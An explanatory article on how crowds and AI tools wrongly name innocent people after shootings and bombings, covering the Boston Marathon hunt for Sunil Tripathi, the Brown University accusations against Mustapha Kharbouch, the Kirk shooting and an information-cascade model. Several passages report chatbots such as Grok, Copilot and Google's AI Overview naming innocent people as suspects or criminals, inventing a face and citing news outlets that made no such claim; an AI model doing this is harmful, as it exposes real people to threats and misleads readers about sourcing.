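# Wrong-person identification in crowdsourced and AI-assisted manhunts

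## What counts as a wrong-person identification in a public manhunt?

After a shooting, a bombing or a scandal, people online often try to identify who was responsible, and they often settle on someone who had nothing to do with it. Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was in Toronto on 10 September 2025 when a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Thousands of posts soon claimed Mallinson was the killer and a registered Democrat from Utah. He found out when his daughter phoned him, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk's shooter on social media* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

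The mistake apparently began with Mallinson's supposed resemblance to a man whom police detained soon after the shooting and then released. An X account called Fox 11 Reno linked Mallinson to the killing. The account had no connection to any Fox station and seems to have existed to earn advertising money. Other users repeated the claim and credited it to "Fox", and one post drew nearly 3 million views. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, then produced replies that named Mallinson as a suspect caught at the scene. He told CHCH, an Ontario television station, that he and the other man were both old, bald and "spectacled" but otherwise not alike at all.

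A crowdsourced manhunt is an effort by many members of the public, mostly online, to name or find a person sought after an event. A wrong-person identification is a public claim that someone is the person sought when they are not. Such a claim can be wrong about who someone is or what they did. Mallinson was the wrong person. The man whom police detained in Utah was at the scene, and people sharing videos of his arrest had his name right, but he was not the gunman.

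This is narrower than a false accusation. In September 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe accused seven members of a Cornell University fraternity of a gang rape in 2024. Strangers then threatened a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania who never attended Cornell but has the same first and last name as one of the seven, as Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel reported in *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (2026). Anyone who called the student one of the accused made a wrong-person identification. Someone who named the man Doe actually accuses did not, even if a court later rejects her claim. (Posting that man's phone number would still be doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details without consent.)

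A post that presents someone as a possible suspect counts as an identification even when it is phrased as a question, because readers still connect that person's face with the crime. During the search for Charlie Kirk's killer, a former Trump campaign aide posted two photographs side by side with the words "shooter identified?", amplifying a rumour about a woman who had no part in the killing, The Advocate reported. She was a 29-year-old paralegal who was at home in Washington state when Kirk died, and she received threats full of slurs, according to TRT World's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks false accusations, victims fear retaliation*.

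### Witness, suspect, convict

Police and courts distinguish between several roles, and the evidence behind each differs greatly. A witness saw or knows something. A suspect is someone who investigators think may have committed the crime. A person charged faces a formal accusation, which in serious federal cases in the United States normally comes from a grand jury. *Grand Jury*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, describes the grand jury's main job as deciding whether there is probable cause to believe that someone committed a federal offence. A person convicted has pleaded guilty, or a court has found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt. During an investigation, federal prosecutors also distinguish between a "subject", who is anyone whose conduct falls within the investigation's scope, and a "target", who is someone whom substantial evidence links to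 a crime and whom the prosecutor regards as a likely defendant.

"Person of interest" has no fixed place in this order. CUNY's *Legal language*, a guide for journalism students, explains that the plain meaning is someone police want to speak to and have not accused of the crime, perhaps only a potential witness. According to Shaw's *Dilemma of Interest* (2006), Senator Chuck Grassley asked the Justice Department in 2002 for any document that defined the term. His press release on the department's answer said that there was no formal definition, policy or standard of evidence. A spokesman for an association of police chiefs told Shaw that officers often use the term as a euphemism for "suspect", partly so that the person will answer questions without a lawyer.

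Readers have some reason to take "person of interest" to mean "suspect". Many persons of interest are eventually charged, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Compound interest* observes, and police themselves often treat them as suspects. But the inference can do serious harm when it is wrong. Robert Lutner, a concrete worker in Idaho, visited friends in 2005 the day before police found three people dead in their house and two children missing. He called the sheriff's hotline to offer information and, by his account, nobody called back. Police then released his mugshot and called him a person of interest. One local reporter took this to mean that Lutner might know where the children were. On national television, an anchor said the authorities had "tracked down" Lutner, although he had contacted them himself. Police cleared him within days, but he had already received hate mail.

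Online posts go further and call people "the shooter" whatever their role. Abels, Tuquero and Briceño (2025) report in *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that police in Utah took two people into custody on the day Kirk died and released both. Neither had shot him. One of them, the bald man in the videos, faced a charge of obstruction. People were matching Mallinson's face to this man's, so even a perfect match would have led them to someone who had not shot Kirk.

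The same thing happened in December 2025 after a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island. Users on X accused a Brown student, whose email address and picture then spread alongside death threats. McCarthy reported in *Misinformation complicated Brown University shooting probe* that a member of a law enforcement agency on the case told AFP the student had never even been a person of interest.

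### Six routes to a wrong name

Wrong names arise in a handful of ways, and none of them needs much malice except the hoax.

- Resemblance. Someone looks like a person in released footage, or like a person in handcuffs. At Brown, users went beyond the face and compared the student's body and gait with police video.
- A shared name, which produces a namesake error. After two gunmen attacked a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, posts gave the correct name of one attacker, Naveed Akram, with a photograph of another Sydney man called Naveed Akram, who told reporters that he was "terrified" to leave his home, according to NDTV's *I Could Not Sleep*.
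- A coincidence that looks suspicious. Brown took down web pages that mentioned the accused student, as a safety measure, and users read this as a cover-up. The paralegal in Washington state came under suspicion because another user's profile had vanished and people assumed that hers was his new one.
- A deliberate hoax. Pranksters have named the same American comedian, Sam Hyde, after mass shootings for almost a decade, and they named him again after Kirk's death.
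- An invented face. In January 2026 users asked Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the immigration agent who had shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and Grok generated a face.
- A machine answer that joins a real name to the wrong role. Google's AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above search results, described the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest, CBS News found.

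The last of these can happen without a manhunt. In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, which wrongly described him as a convicted child abuser and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. He had spent years reporting on criminal trials under his own byline, and Copilot attributed to him the crimes he had covered, as Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) describes.

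Real cases tend to combine several of these routes. The generated face from Minneapolis circulated with the name Steve Grove, and nobody has clearly established where that name came from. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), by the next morning people were attacking the Facebook page of Steven Grove, a gun-shop owner in Missouri, and directing anger at Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. News organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, so both men were targeted over a name that was not the agent's.

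The Bondi Beach case involved several kinds of false identification. Besides the namesake, Wise, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *False claims misidentify men as Bondi Beach shooters*, found photographs of a magazine writer doctored to add a beard. They also found a Facebook profile for an Israeli called "David Cohen", which was probably AI-generated and had buttons with labels such as "Ernsage". The profile is a borderline case because, strictly speaking, it accused no real person. But many people have that name, and the Minneapolis case shows how quickly people can attach a name to someone real.

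Publishing the right name should reduce guesses based on resemblance, but it also leads users to accuse people who share that name. *Online 'witch hunt' sweeps up Asians misidentified as US rape accused* (Chopra, 2026) reports that anger over the Cornell case reached people who share the accused man's name but live outside the United States and look nothing like him. Even a partial match can lead to an accusation. After the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, users accused an Ontario woman, apparently because she had a surname that the killer's mother had also used. Police issued an official clearing, a public statement that the woman was not involved, according to Global News' *Disinformation experts warn of dire consequences in online hunt for blame*.

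### What goes into the AI tools and what comes out

People named the wrong suspects long before any of this software was publicly available, most famously after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. People now also use three kinds of tool to identify suspects.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face search | One photograph of an unknown person | The most similar faces from a gallery (the collection the software looks through), often with links to where each picture came from |
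| Enhancement | A blurred, small or partly covered image | A sharp image, with the missing detail generated by the software |
| Live-search chatbot | A question in ordinary words | A written answer, drawn from posts and pages that the chatbot retrieves at that moment |

A face search returns real people, who may or may not include the person in the photograph, while enhancement produces a face that may belong to nobody. The enhancement used in Minneapolis was unmasking, in which software invents whatever the mask hides. PolitiFact concluded that Grok's filling in of part of the agent's face produced a fictional result. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that such a picture can be clear but still "devoid of reality" when used to identify someone.

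A live-search chatbot comes closest to making the identification itself, because its output already states a name and a role. It can also make the claim look better sourced than it is. Grok attributed Mallinson's identification to CNN and the New York Times, neither of which had made it, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Grok also credited an invented "Edward Crabtree" with tackling one of the Bondi Beach gunmen. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reported that the name came from a website registered on the day of the attack. This case falls outside the definition of a wrong-person identification because nobody was hunting the bystander, but an invented culprit could get into an answer the same way.

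### More likely in what sense?

Whether such tools make wrong-person identifications "more or less likely" depends on which of three quantities one means: the number of people who attempt an identification (N), the share of those attempts that name the wrong person (w), or how widely a wrong name spreads, measured for example by its average number of views (v). The number of wrong identifications is N × w, and their total views are N × w × v.

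The error rate, the number of wrong identifications and the total views they receive can move in different directions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 people each try to name a suspect, 80% of them are wrong, and each wrong name gets 1,000 views. That makes 80 wrong identifications and 80,000 views. Then suppose a new tool halves the error rate to 40% but makes trying so easy that 300 people do it, while the platform's corrections cut the average views per wrong name to 500. That makes 120 wrong identifications and 60,000 views. The error rate and total views have fallen but the number of wrong identifications has risen, and someone arguing about AI and manhunts could truthfully cite any of these results.

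The tools seem to affect different quantities. Enhancement plausibly raises N, because a sharp face is easier to look for than a blurred figure. During the Brown search, Rhode Island officials warned that AI-enhanced versions of their images could lead to more misidentifications. A face search could lower w when the right person is in the gallery, but it could also raise N because people can use it without knowing the place or the people. Chatbots can move v in either direction. CBS News counted ten Grok posts that misidentified Kirk's killer, while other Grok replies described the link to Mallinson as unconfirmed or discredited.

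A count of wrong-person identifications leaves out cases where an altered image makes a correct identification look wrong but no innocent person is falsely accused. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes one such case. After police arrested Tyler Robinson for Kirk's murder, some users compared his mugshot with an AI-altered copy of an FBI photograph, saw differences, and doubted that officials had the right man.

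None of the three quantities is easy to measure. The thousands of posts about Mallinson were mostly repeats of one identification, so they count toward v, not N. The share w is harder to measure, because fact-checkers and reporters write about wrong names that have already spread. A guess that nobody repeated leaves little trace, and a correct tip sent privately to the police leaves none in public, so we can't calculate an error rate from news stories about errors. Views can be counted, but they measure screens rather than people and don't show how long a claim lasts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205*, an entry recording the false claims about Kirk's death, itself describes the retired banker from Toronto as "Utah Democrat Michael Mallinson".

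## What happened after the Boston Marathon bombing?

The manhunt after the Boston Marathon bombing is unusually well documented because a team at the University of Washington began collecting tweets about the attack less than three hours after it happened. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) counted how often people wrongly named Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, and how often they corrected the error. His name came up near the end of a hunt that had already gone wrong.

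### People with bags

Two bombs exploded near the finish line at 2:49 pm on Monday 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The next day a user of Reddit, a site where users create and moderate forums, started one called r/findbostonbombers, according to The California Aggie's *(Social) media blunder*. The plan was to sort through photographs of the crowd and pass anything useful to the FBI. The founder posted as oops777 and described himself as a 23-year-old professional poker player from England. Morris reported in *Leader of chaotic Reddit bomber manhunt lashes out at media* that about 3,000 people joined him.

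The forum's moderator told users to find people carrying black bags and post anyone who looked suspicious, so that others could follow those people from one image to the next. He argued that thousands of volunteers would beat "a select few very smart investigators", according to The Fiscal Times' *Boston Bombers Caught by Cops, Community, Cameras* (2013), a reprint of a Washington Post report. Users circled people with backpacks and compared the bags' straps and buckles with FBI pictures of the remains of a bag that had held a bomb. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, ran a similar search and picked out a man in a blue robe and two men in matching black jackets.

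Police were also looking at bags, but they had video that could show whether someone had left one behind. That is much stronger evidence than carrying a bag, which plenty of people do at a marathon, and a single photograph can't show it. More than a dozen investigators went through hundreds of hours of video in a warehouse, and one agent watched the same segment 400 times. They settled on two men in baseball caps who had carried heavy black bags into the crowd and left without them. Investigators also had a witness, Jeffrey Bauman, who had lost both legs in the explosion and wrote from his hospital bed that he had seen a man put down a bag.

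Hern (2013) reported in *When crowdsourcing goes wrong* that neither of the men in caps had appeared in any of Reddit's hunts. If that is right, everyone the forum picked out before the FBI published its photographs was innocent. VICE called the forum's suspects "basically a list of nonwhite males with backpacks". In an essay on 17 April, Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic warned that Reddit users were acting as vigilantes. Nextgov republished the essay as *Hey Reddit, Enough Boston Bombing Vigilantism* (2013).

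By Thursday 18 April the New York Post had put two of these people, teenage runners from the Boston area, on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". Alvarez (2013) reported in *Why Reddit, 4chan Attempt to ID Marathon Bomber Went Bad* that someone had already posted one runner's name online and that he was using Facebook to say he hadn't done it. One of the two went to the police in tears to clear his name. John Miller of CBS reported that the authorities were not looking for either of them. Reddit removed posts about the pair and told users in capital letters to stop. The Post's editor, Col Allan, defended the front page, according to Mediaite's *Reddit Apologizes For Fueling ‘Online Witch Hunts’ Following Boston Marathon Bombing*. The two runners later sued the newspaper.

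The founder of r/findbostonbombers blamed the press, telling Morris that the images were going only to the FBI until the media got involved. This can't be quite right, since anyone could read the forum and users were sending their theories to the wider internet. But he had a point, because the press reached more people. Most people who see a front page also assume that the newspaper has checked it, whereas people who see a circled image on a forum know it is guesswork.

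### Why the FBI published its photographs

Shortly after 5 pm that Thursday, the FBI released photographs and video of the two men in caps and asked the public to identify them. Two days later, law enforcement officials told the Washington Post that they had released the images partly to limit the damage to people whom the media and internet users were wrongly targeting. GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) also lists damping down rumours as one reason for the release.

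The officials also gave less high-minded reasons for releasing the two men's pictures. They worried that a news outlet would publish the pictures first, and that the public, having just seen the press smear two innocent runners, would feel sorry for the real suspects too. They also wanted to keep camera crews and amateur detectives from reaching the suspects before the police did. At the news conference, the FBI's Richard DesLauriers asked people to look only at the bureau's pictures.

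So the earlier misidentifications probably influenced the decision to release the photographs, though perhaps more its timing than its substance. Investigators had pictures of the suspects but didn't know their names. Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, said he had been told that face-recognition software failed to identify the men, although both had pictures in official databases (researchers later repeated that search as an experiment). That was reason enough to ask the public for help. David Weinstein, a former federal prosecutor, gave the same explanation to the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Washington Examiner. He said that without the release the suspects might have stayed free for weeks or months, with time to flee or attack again. The officials who stressed the protection of innocent people were also speaking after the release had turned out to have harmful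 consequences. The brothers in the photographs, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, killed a campus police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that night, and Davis conceded that publication may have "forced their hands". He still thought it was right, because he believed they were planning more attacks.

The appeal produced the correct names, and the brothers' aunt was among those who phoned the FBI's tip line. But it did not stop the guessing online. Within about two hours, people were looking for someone who resembled the man in the white cap, whom the FBI called Suspect 2, instead of searching crowds for a suspicious stranger.

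### How Sunil Tripathi became a suspect

Tripathi was 22 and studied philosophy at Brown University in Rhode Island. He suffered from depression and had been missing since 16 March. His family had been publicising his face for a month, through the press and a Facebook page called "Help Us Find Sunil Tripathi". The publicity probably made him easier to think of when the FBI released its blurred pictures. Because he was missing, he couldn't answer the accusation, and his family couldn't say where he had been on the day of the bombing.

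At 7:38 pm a Twitter user wrote that some might think Tripathi looked like "the kid in Boston", but that the photographs were too grainy to be sure. A minute later one of Tripathi's former high-school classmates remarked on the resemblance. At 7:47 another user stated that he was one of the bombers. In *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (2015), Maddock, Starbird and colleagues thought the first tweets they found were independent of each other. On Reddit a user called pizzatime asked, "Is missing student Sunil Tripathi Marathon Bomber #2?" Sources disagree on whether the idea first appeared on Reddit or Twitter.

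All this showed only that several people saw a likeness in poor photographs. The classmate's remark seemed more credible because she had known him, but she was looking at the same blurred images as everyone else. Nobody had any evidence that Tripathi had been in Boston.

Some users raised good objections at the time. Dissenters in the Reddit thread brought up Tripathi's height, according to Angry Asian Man's *Sunil Tripathi is still missing. And is not a bombing suspect* (2013). Another Reddit user wrote, "Leave the missing guy alone". One Twitter user wrote that Tripathi was 6 feet 2 inches tall and that Suspect 2 didn't look it. Height was a better test than comparing faces, but the FBI had declined to comment on the suspects' heights, so there was no official figure to check against.

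The family began receiving hateful messages on their Facebook page and took it down shortly after 10 pm. At least one Twitter user called the page's disappearance "weird". Users were just as suspicious in 2025 when Brown University took down web pages.

Even so, between 8 pm and 2 am people posted only one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the bombing, most of them speculative. At 2:42 am, as police fought the brothers in the suburb of Watertown and thousands of people listened to police radio online, a Twitter user who had been following the rumour praised everyone for trying to "be right, not first". A minute later he posted that Boston police had identified two suspects, and that Tripathi was the second. At 2:50 a cameraman for a CBS station repeated the claim and added the word "scanner", which made it seem to come from police radio.

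The supposed first suspect came from a misunderstanding. An officer spelled out a surname over the radio, "M as in Mike", and a listener took "Mike" to be a first name. The surname had nothing to do with the bombing, as CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains. Tripathi's name is harder to explain. Madrigal listened a dozen times to the audio from just before the 2:43 tweet and heard nothing resembling the name, according to a passage quoted in International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*. Groups of volunteers searched the scanner logs and didn't find it either.

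Some people still insisted that they had heard it. In *#BostonBombing*, the Virginia Tech computer scientist Luther writes that Madrigal considered whether the man who posted the names might have been mistaken or the recordings might be incomplete. The second possibility is hard to rule out, but someone who had spent the evening reading about Tripathi could easily have mistaken static for his name. The tweet also did not independently confirm the Reddit theory, because its writer already knew the theory. At 3:20 am another listener pointed out that police had repeatedly described the missing suspect as "light skinned, white".

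Starbird and colleagues found that false tweets about Tripathi rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes between 2:40 and 3 am. Reporters from Politico, BuzzFeed and Newsweek reposted his name, according to Poynter. The Dish's *Suspects Identified* (2013) preserves some of the posts, including one by a BuzzFeed journalist who wrote that "Reddit was right" according to the scanner. Luke Russert of NBC wrote that if Reddit had got this right, it had changed the game for ever. Nolan Hicks, by contrast, reminded his followers that scanner reports are always unconfirmed. The reposts added no new evidence, because the journalists were getting the name from Twitter rather than from the police.

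The scanner story continued to circulate after the accusation against Tripathi was dropped. Later that day, after news organisations had named the brothers, Hern wrote that Boston police had broadcast Tripathi's name by mistake. The American Conservative's *Boston Marathon Suspects and Non-Suspects* (2013) quotes a passage in which the press critic Ryan Chittum also blamed a police dispatcher. Both men criticised Reddit's amateur detectives but accepted the crowd's claim that the name had come from the police scanner.

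Tweets quoting an NBC statement that Tripathi was not a suspect began to multiply at about 5:21 am. The Associated Press and others named the Tsarnaevs before 7 am, and at 6:48 corrections overtook false claims and stayed ahead. False claims had outnumbered corrections for about four hours, though The Dish cited the episode as proof that Twitter "quickly self-corrects". Maddock and colleagues found that the decisive rises in corrections came when users shared reports by NBC and the AP. Twitter users spread the correction, and some had disputed the claim from the start, but the information that disproved it came from reporters with sources in the investigation.

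### The family's night

Sangeeta Tripathi, Sunil's sister, told NPR that she received more than 58 calls from the media between 3 am and 4:11 am. Her mother kept wanting to answer in case Sunil was calling. A reporter from Talking Points Memo left a voicemail stating as fact that Sunil had been identified on the police scanner as a potential suspect. Another reporter told Sangeeta that this was her "one opportunity" to save her brother's life. Television trucks came to the house.

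Sunil's family knew he was unwell. They thought he might still be alive and feared he was reading that he was a wanted terrorist. After the actual suspects were named, the family phoned back every journalist who had called to say they were still looking for him. They restored the Facebook page, and thousands of people posted photographs of messages to Sunil written on their hands.

On Monday 22 April Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, published an apology. He wrote that some activity on the site had "fueled online witch hunts and dangerous speculation", apologised to the Tripathis and hoped for Sunil's safe return. The next day Brown's rowing team found a body in the water at a park in Providence. On 25 April officials used dental records to confirm that it was Sunil. He had taken his own life on 16 March, the day he disappeared, a month before the bombing.

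The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing* quotes a journalist living away from India who followed the tweets that night and grew increasingly afraid of retribution against Indians in the United States. After news of Tripathi's death, a Facebook user falsely claimed that racists had killed him over the mistaken identity, but withdrew the claim when someone else explained how he had died.

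### Five false tweets for every correction

Starbird and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts between 15 and 21 April, using the search words boston, bomb, explosion, marathon and blast. They chose three false rumours and used further search terms to find the tweets about each. They then labelled every distinct tweet as misinformation, correction or other, and applied the same label to all its copies.

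| Rumour | False tweets | Corrections | False tweets per correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 |
| US special forces or security contractors carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 |

An earlier study of Twitter after the 2010 earthquake in Chile found about one false tweet per correction, which encouraged the hope that crowds would expose rumours by themselves. The ratio was much worse for all three Boston rumours. The Tripathi rumour had the best ratio of the three, probably because an official answer replaced the wrong name with the right ones within hours.

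The 5:1 figure covers the whole collection period, and many of the corrections came after the accusation had collapsed, when users were scolding each other for having believed it. Anyone who looked up Tripathi's name at 3 am that night would have seen a far smaller share of corrections. The figure may also be biased in the other direction, because a reply such as "that's not him" would not appear in the data unless it included one of the five search words. The collection also had outages and a cap of 50 tweets a second, and it covers Reddit and Facebook posts only where tweets linked to them.

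The follow-up by Maddock and colleagues separated confident claims from speculation and hedged repetition, and outright corrections from sceptical questions. Combining these categories gives nearly the same ratio, so it doesn't depend much on how the coders classified the tweets. They also found that 80% of the confident false tweets were reposts, compared with about half of the tweets that questioned the claim. Some people made the good argument that Tripathi was too tall to be the suspect, but comparatively few others passed it on.

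A separate study found that 29% of nearly 8 million tweets about the bombing were rumours or fake content and 20% were accurate information, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013). The 29% covers every kind of rumour, so we can't tell from it how much concerned suspects.

### Reddit, Twitter or the press?

Reddit took most of the blame, and the founder of r/findbostonbombers accepted some of it. Asked afterwards whether the forum had been worth it, he answered, "Not even slightly". But according to BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*, Martin pointed out that the main thread about Tripathi was elsewhere on Reddit, so closing r/findbostonbombers would not have helped Tripathi. Project DISCO's *Observations on Reddit’s Apology* argued that the company should not have apologised, because doing so would create unrealistic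 expectations of sites that host other people's posts.

Martin's defence works for the forum but less well for Reddit as a whole. Many of the early tweets linked to one particular Reddit thread, and links to Reddit rose before the conversation moved to Twitter. The first tweets suggest that people would have noticed the resemblance without Reddit. But in the thread, users turned scattered remarks into a theory, with side-by-side photographs, that the scanner claim could then appear to prove.

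Twitter users did more to spread the rumour. The Reddit theory had produced few tweets for six hours, until the false police confirmation raised the rate to more than 400 a minute. Journalists' reposts then made the rumour more visible. They also made it more credible, because a reporter's repost implies some checking, although here there had been none. The tweet counts do not separate journalists from other users, so they do not show how much of the surge journalists caused. News organisations were also directly responsible for the phone calls and the trucks outside the house, but some of them deserve credit for ending the rumour.

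Online users had picked out the two runners, and Hern thought that Reddit and 4chan had probably influenced what the New York Post printed, though he admitted that the link was hard to trace. But the newspaper alone decided to put the runners on its front page, and its editors had time to call the police first.

Listening to the scanner could serve a legitimate purpose. Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photojournalist covering the search, told CJR that Reddit's transcripts had led him to an FBI search and a National Guard staging area, both of which he photographed. He also posted basic advice for the transcribers, in which he classed it as "Unethical" to include the names of suspects, victims and "people who were just in the area".

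## How do crowds become confident in the wrong name?

Nobody who named Sunil Tripathi had evidence that he had been in Boston, but thousands of people repeated the accusation as fact. In December 2025, users on X similarly and wrongly decided that Mustapha Kharbouch, a student at Brown University, had carried out the shooting there. His case is a good test of explanations for such confidence, because police later identified the gunman from physical evidence and many of the posts about Kharbouch have known dates.

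### The accusation against Mustapha Kharbouch

The gunman at Brown University killed two students and wounded nine other people on Saturday 13 December. Police held a man in his twenties but released him on Sunday evening, leaving them with no known suspect, according to Michigan Public's *Gunman remains at large two days after deadly shooting at Brown University* (2025). They had video, mostly from home security cameras, of someone walking near the campus about two hours before the attack. My Hometown Today's *Tips solicited for Brown University still at-large shooter* (2025) gives the public description as about 5 feet 8 inches tall, stocky, and wearing dark clothing, a beanie and a face mask.

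On Monday an anonymous X account, @0hour1, posted Kharbouch's name and put his photograph next to the police image. Kharbouch, a Palestinian student of international affairs and anthropology, had spoken up for Palestinians on campus. Cercone (2025) reports in *Brown University shooting*, a PolitiFact fact-check, that the posts drew hundreds of thousands of views. Other users then falsely claimed that police had identified Kharbouch as the suspect.

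By Tuesday people had noticed that pages mentioning him were disappearing from Brown's website. The podcaster Benny Johnson wrote that Brown seemed to be removing him "in real time". End Wokeness, an account with nearly 4 million followers, asked why the university had scrubbed its site. Alex Jones of Infowars called someone he didn't name a "dead ringer" for the shooter and accused the police and the university of a cover-up. *After the Brown University shooting, right-media baselessly attacked a Palestinian student*, from Media Matters, an advocacy group that monitors conservative media, collects many such statements with their dates. Axios' *Influencers play detective* reports that Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, also amplified claims that the removals were suspicious.

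Brown said that it took down Kharbouch's pages to protect someone's safety. His lawyers gave the same explanation in Muslim Advocates' *Mustapha Kharbouch Responds to Anti-Palestinian Online Smear Campaign* (2025), and said that the pages came down after influencers had tried to connect him to the shooting. Axios gives the reverse order, with people targeting him after his profile vanished, and Cercone found it unclear when the pages were removed. The dates favour the lawyers' account, because @0hour1 posted Kharbouch's picture on Monday, while the posts about missing pages that Media Matters lists date from Tuesday onwards. If the lawyers are right, people accused Kharbouch, Brown responded by hiding his details, and people then treated that response as evidence for the accusation.

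Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, took questions about the rumour on Tuesday. Without naming Kharbouch, he said that a web page might come down for many reasons and that police would be out looking for the person if the name meant anything to the investigation. This came close to officially clearing Kharbouch, but the accusations continued. The next day a host on the television channel Real America's Voice complained that officials were "not even letting you say his name" and said it felt like a cover-up.

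Kharbouch woke on Tuesday to find strangers accusing him of murder. He described what followed as an "unimaginable nightmare" of non-stop death threats and hate speech, when he wanted to grieve with everyone else at Brown. Some people threatened him with deportation. McCarthy reported that the investor Bill Ackman shared a post that alleged a cover-up, demanded "swift American justice" and declared a war with Islam. Kharbouch's lawyers had to answer police questions about where he had been on the day of the shooting. He also said that friends, staff and strangers had flooded him with messages of support.

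The gunman was Claudio Manuel Neves Valente, a 48-year-old Portuguese national who lived in Miami. Police found him dead in a storage facility in New Hampshire on Thursday 18 December, after a passer-by's Reddit post pointed them to his rental car. He had enrolled at Brown as a physics graduate student in 2000 and gone on leave the following year. Two days after the Brown shooting, he had also killed Nuno Loureiro, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had been his classmate in Portugal in the 1990s. The Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026) records that his DNA matched DNA on ballistic evidence from the classroom building, and that a gun near his body matched the shell casings. Boston 25 News reported that the FBI had concluded that he acted alone and that his actions had no connection to terrorism.

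### Two hundred people who fit

A large enough search will always turn up people who fit a description. If 1 person in 10,000 fits and a crowd looks through 2 million social media profiles, it will find about 200 people who fit. At most one of them is guilty, so without other evidence, each has at most a 1 in 200 chance of being guilty. If the culprit's profile is not among the 2 million, none of them is guilty.

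Someone who sees only one of the 200 learns that just 1 innocent person in 10,000 would fit so well, and is likely to conclude that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that this person is innocent. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The more people the crowd looked through to find the match, the weaker it is as evidence. If police had a shortlist of ten people, one of whom had to be guilty, the same match would be nearly conclusive, because the chance that any of the nine innocent people also fitted would be less than 1 in 1,000.

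The description of the Brown gunman fitted far more than 1 person in 10,000. FBI analysts estimated his height at 5 feet 7 to 5 feet 9 by comparing him with fixed objects in doorbell footage, such as a fence gate. The method was careful, but many men are that tall. If, as a rough illustration, 1 in 50 of the 20,000 people who received Brown's emergency alert fitted the description, that would be 400 people. Neves Valente probably wasn't one of them, since he had formally left the university in 2003. Anyone searching for the gunman among Brown's current students could have found many people who matched the description without finding him.

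A description can also rule out the right person. Neves Valente's driving licence gave his height as 5 feet 9, while police investigating the professor's killing circulated a description of a man about 6 feet tall. They may not have been describing him, but if they were, a careful amateur would have ruled him out.

More evidence would have helped if it had been independent of the first match. If 1 person in 20 walks a particular way, checking the walks of 200 people who otherwise fit would leave about ten. Users compared Kharbouch's walk, in video of him at a pro-Palestinian protest, with that of the man in the police footage. But they did not know how many other people walk like that, and they already suspected him, which made it easy to see a likeness. Earlier the same month, the conservative website The Blaze had retracted a story, also based on "gait analysis", that wrongly named a former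 law enforcement officer as the person who planted pipe bombs in Washington in January 2021.

Providence police also used gait, but with better grounds than the amateurs had. Their report lists a "distinctive walk" among the reasons for thinking that various clips showed one man. The clips came from one neighbourhood on one day, so there were few people to confuse him with. Police got Neves Valente's name from the car rental company's records. They then compared his clothes in the company's video with the suspect's, down to a logo on a blue shirt, and later had the DNA evidence.

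### Copying the people who spoke first

Resemblance explains how someone picks out a wrong name, but not why so many others accept it. One possible reason is an information cascade, in which people adopt a claim because others did, regardless of their own evidence. In the best-known model, by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, cascades form even though everyone reasons sensibly.

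Suppose one of two equally likely suspects is the culprit. People name a suspect one after another. Each person has a private clue that points to the culprit with probability p, greater than one half. They can see whom earlier people named, but not those people's clues. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

The first person follows their own clue. The second person names the same culprit if their clue agrees, and flips a coin if it doesn't. If the first two name the same culprit, the third person should too, even with a clue pointing the other way, because the two earlier choices together outweigh a single clue. Everyone after the third person is in the same position, so their clues no longer affect whom they name. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

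The first person is wrong with probability 1 − p. The second person joins them in the error if their own clue is wrong (probability 1 − p) or if it is right but they lose the coin flip (probability p/2). So the first two are both wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − p/2). They disagree with probability p(1 − p), and then the process begins again. Dividing the first figure by the chance that the first two agree gives the overall probability of a wrong cascade:

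(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Suppose people take turns publicly naming one of two suspects, and each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. Once the earlier choices favor one suspect strongly enough, everyone who follows names that suspect, whatever their own clue suggests. This is called a cascade, and it settles on the wrong person about 37% of the time. A single person relying on their own clue would be wrong 40% of the time, so a crowd of any size does barely better than one person. If 101 people with equally good clues voted in secret, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. There is a 94% chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have spoken.

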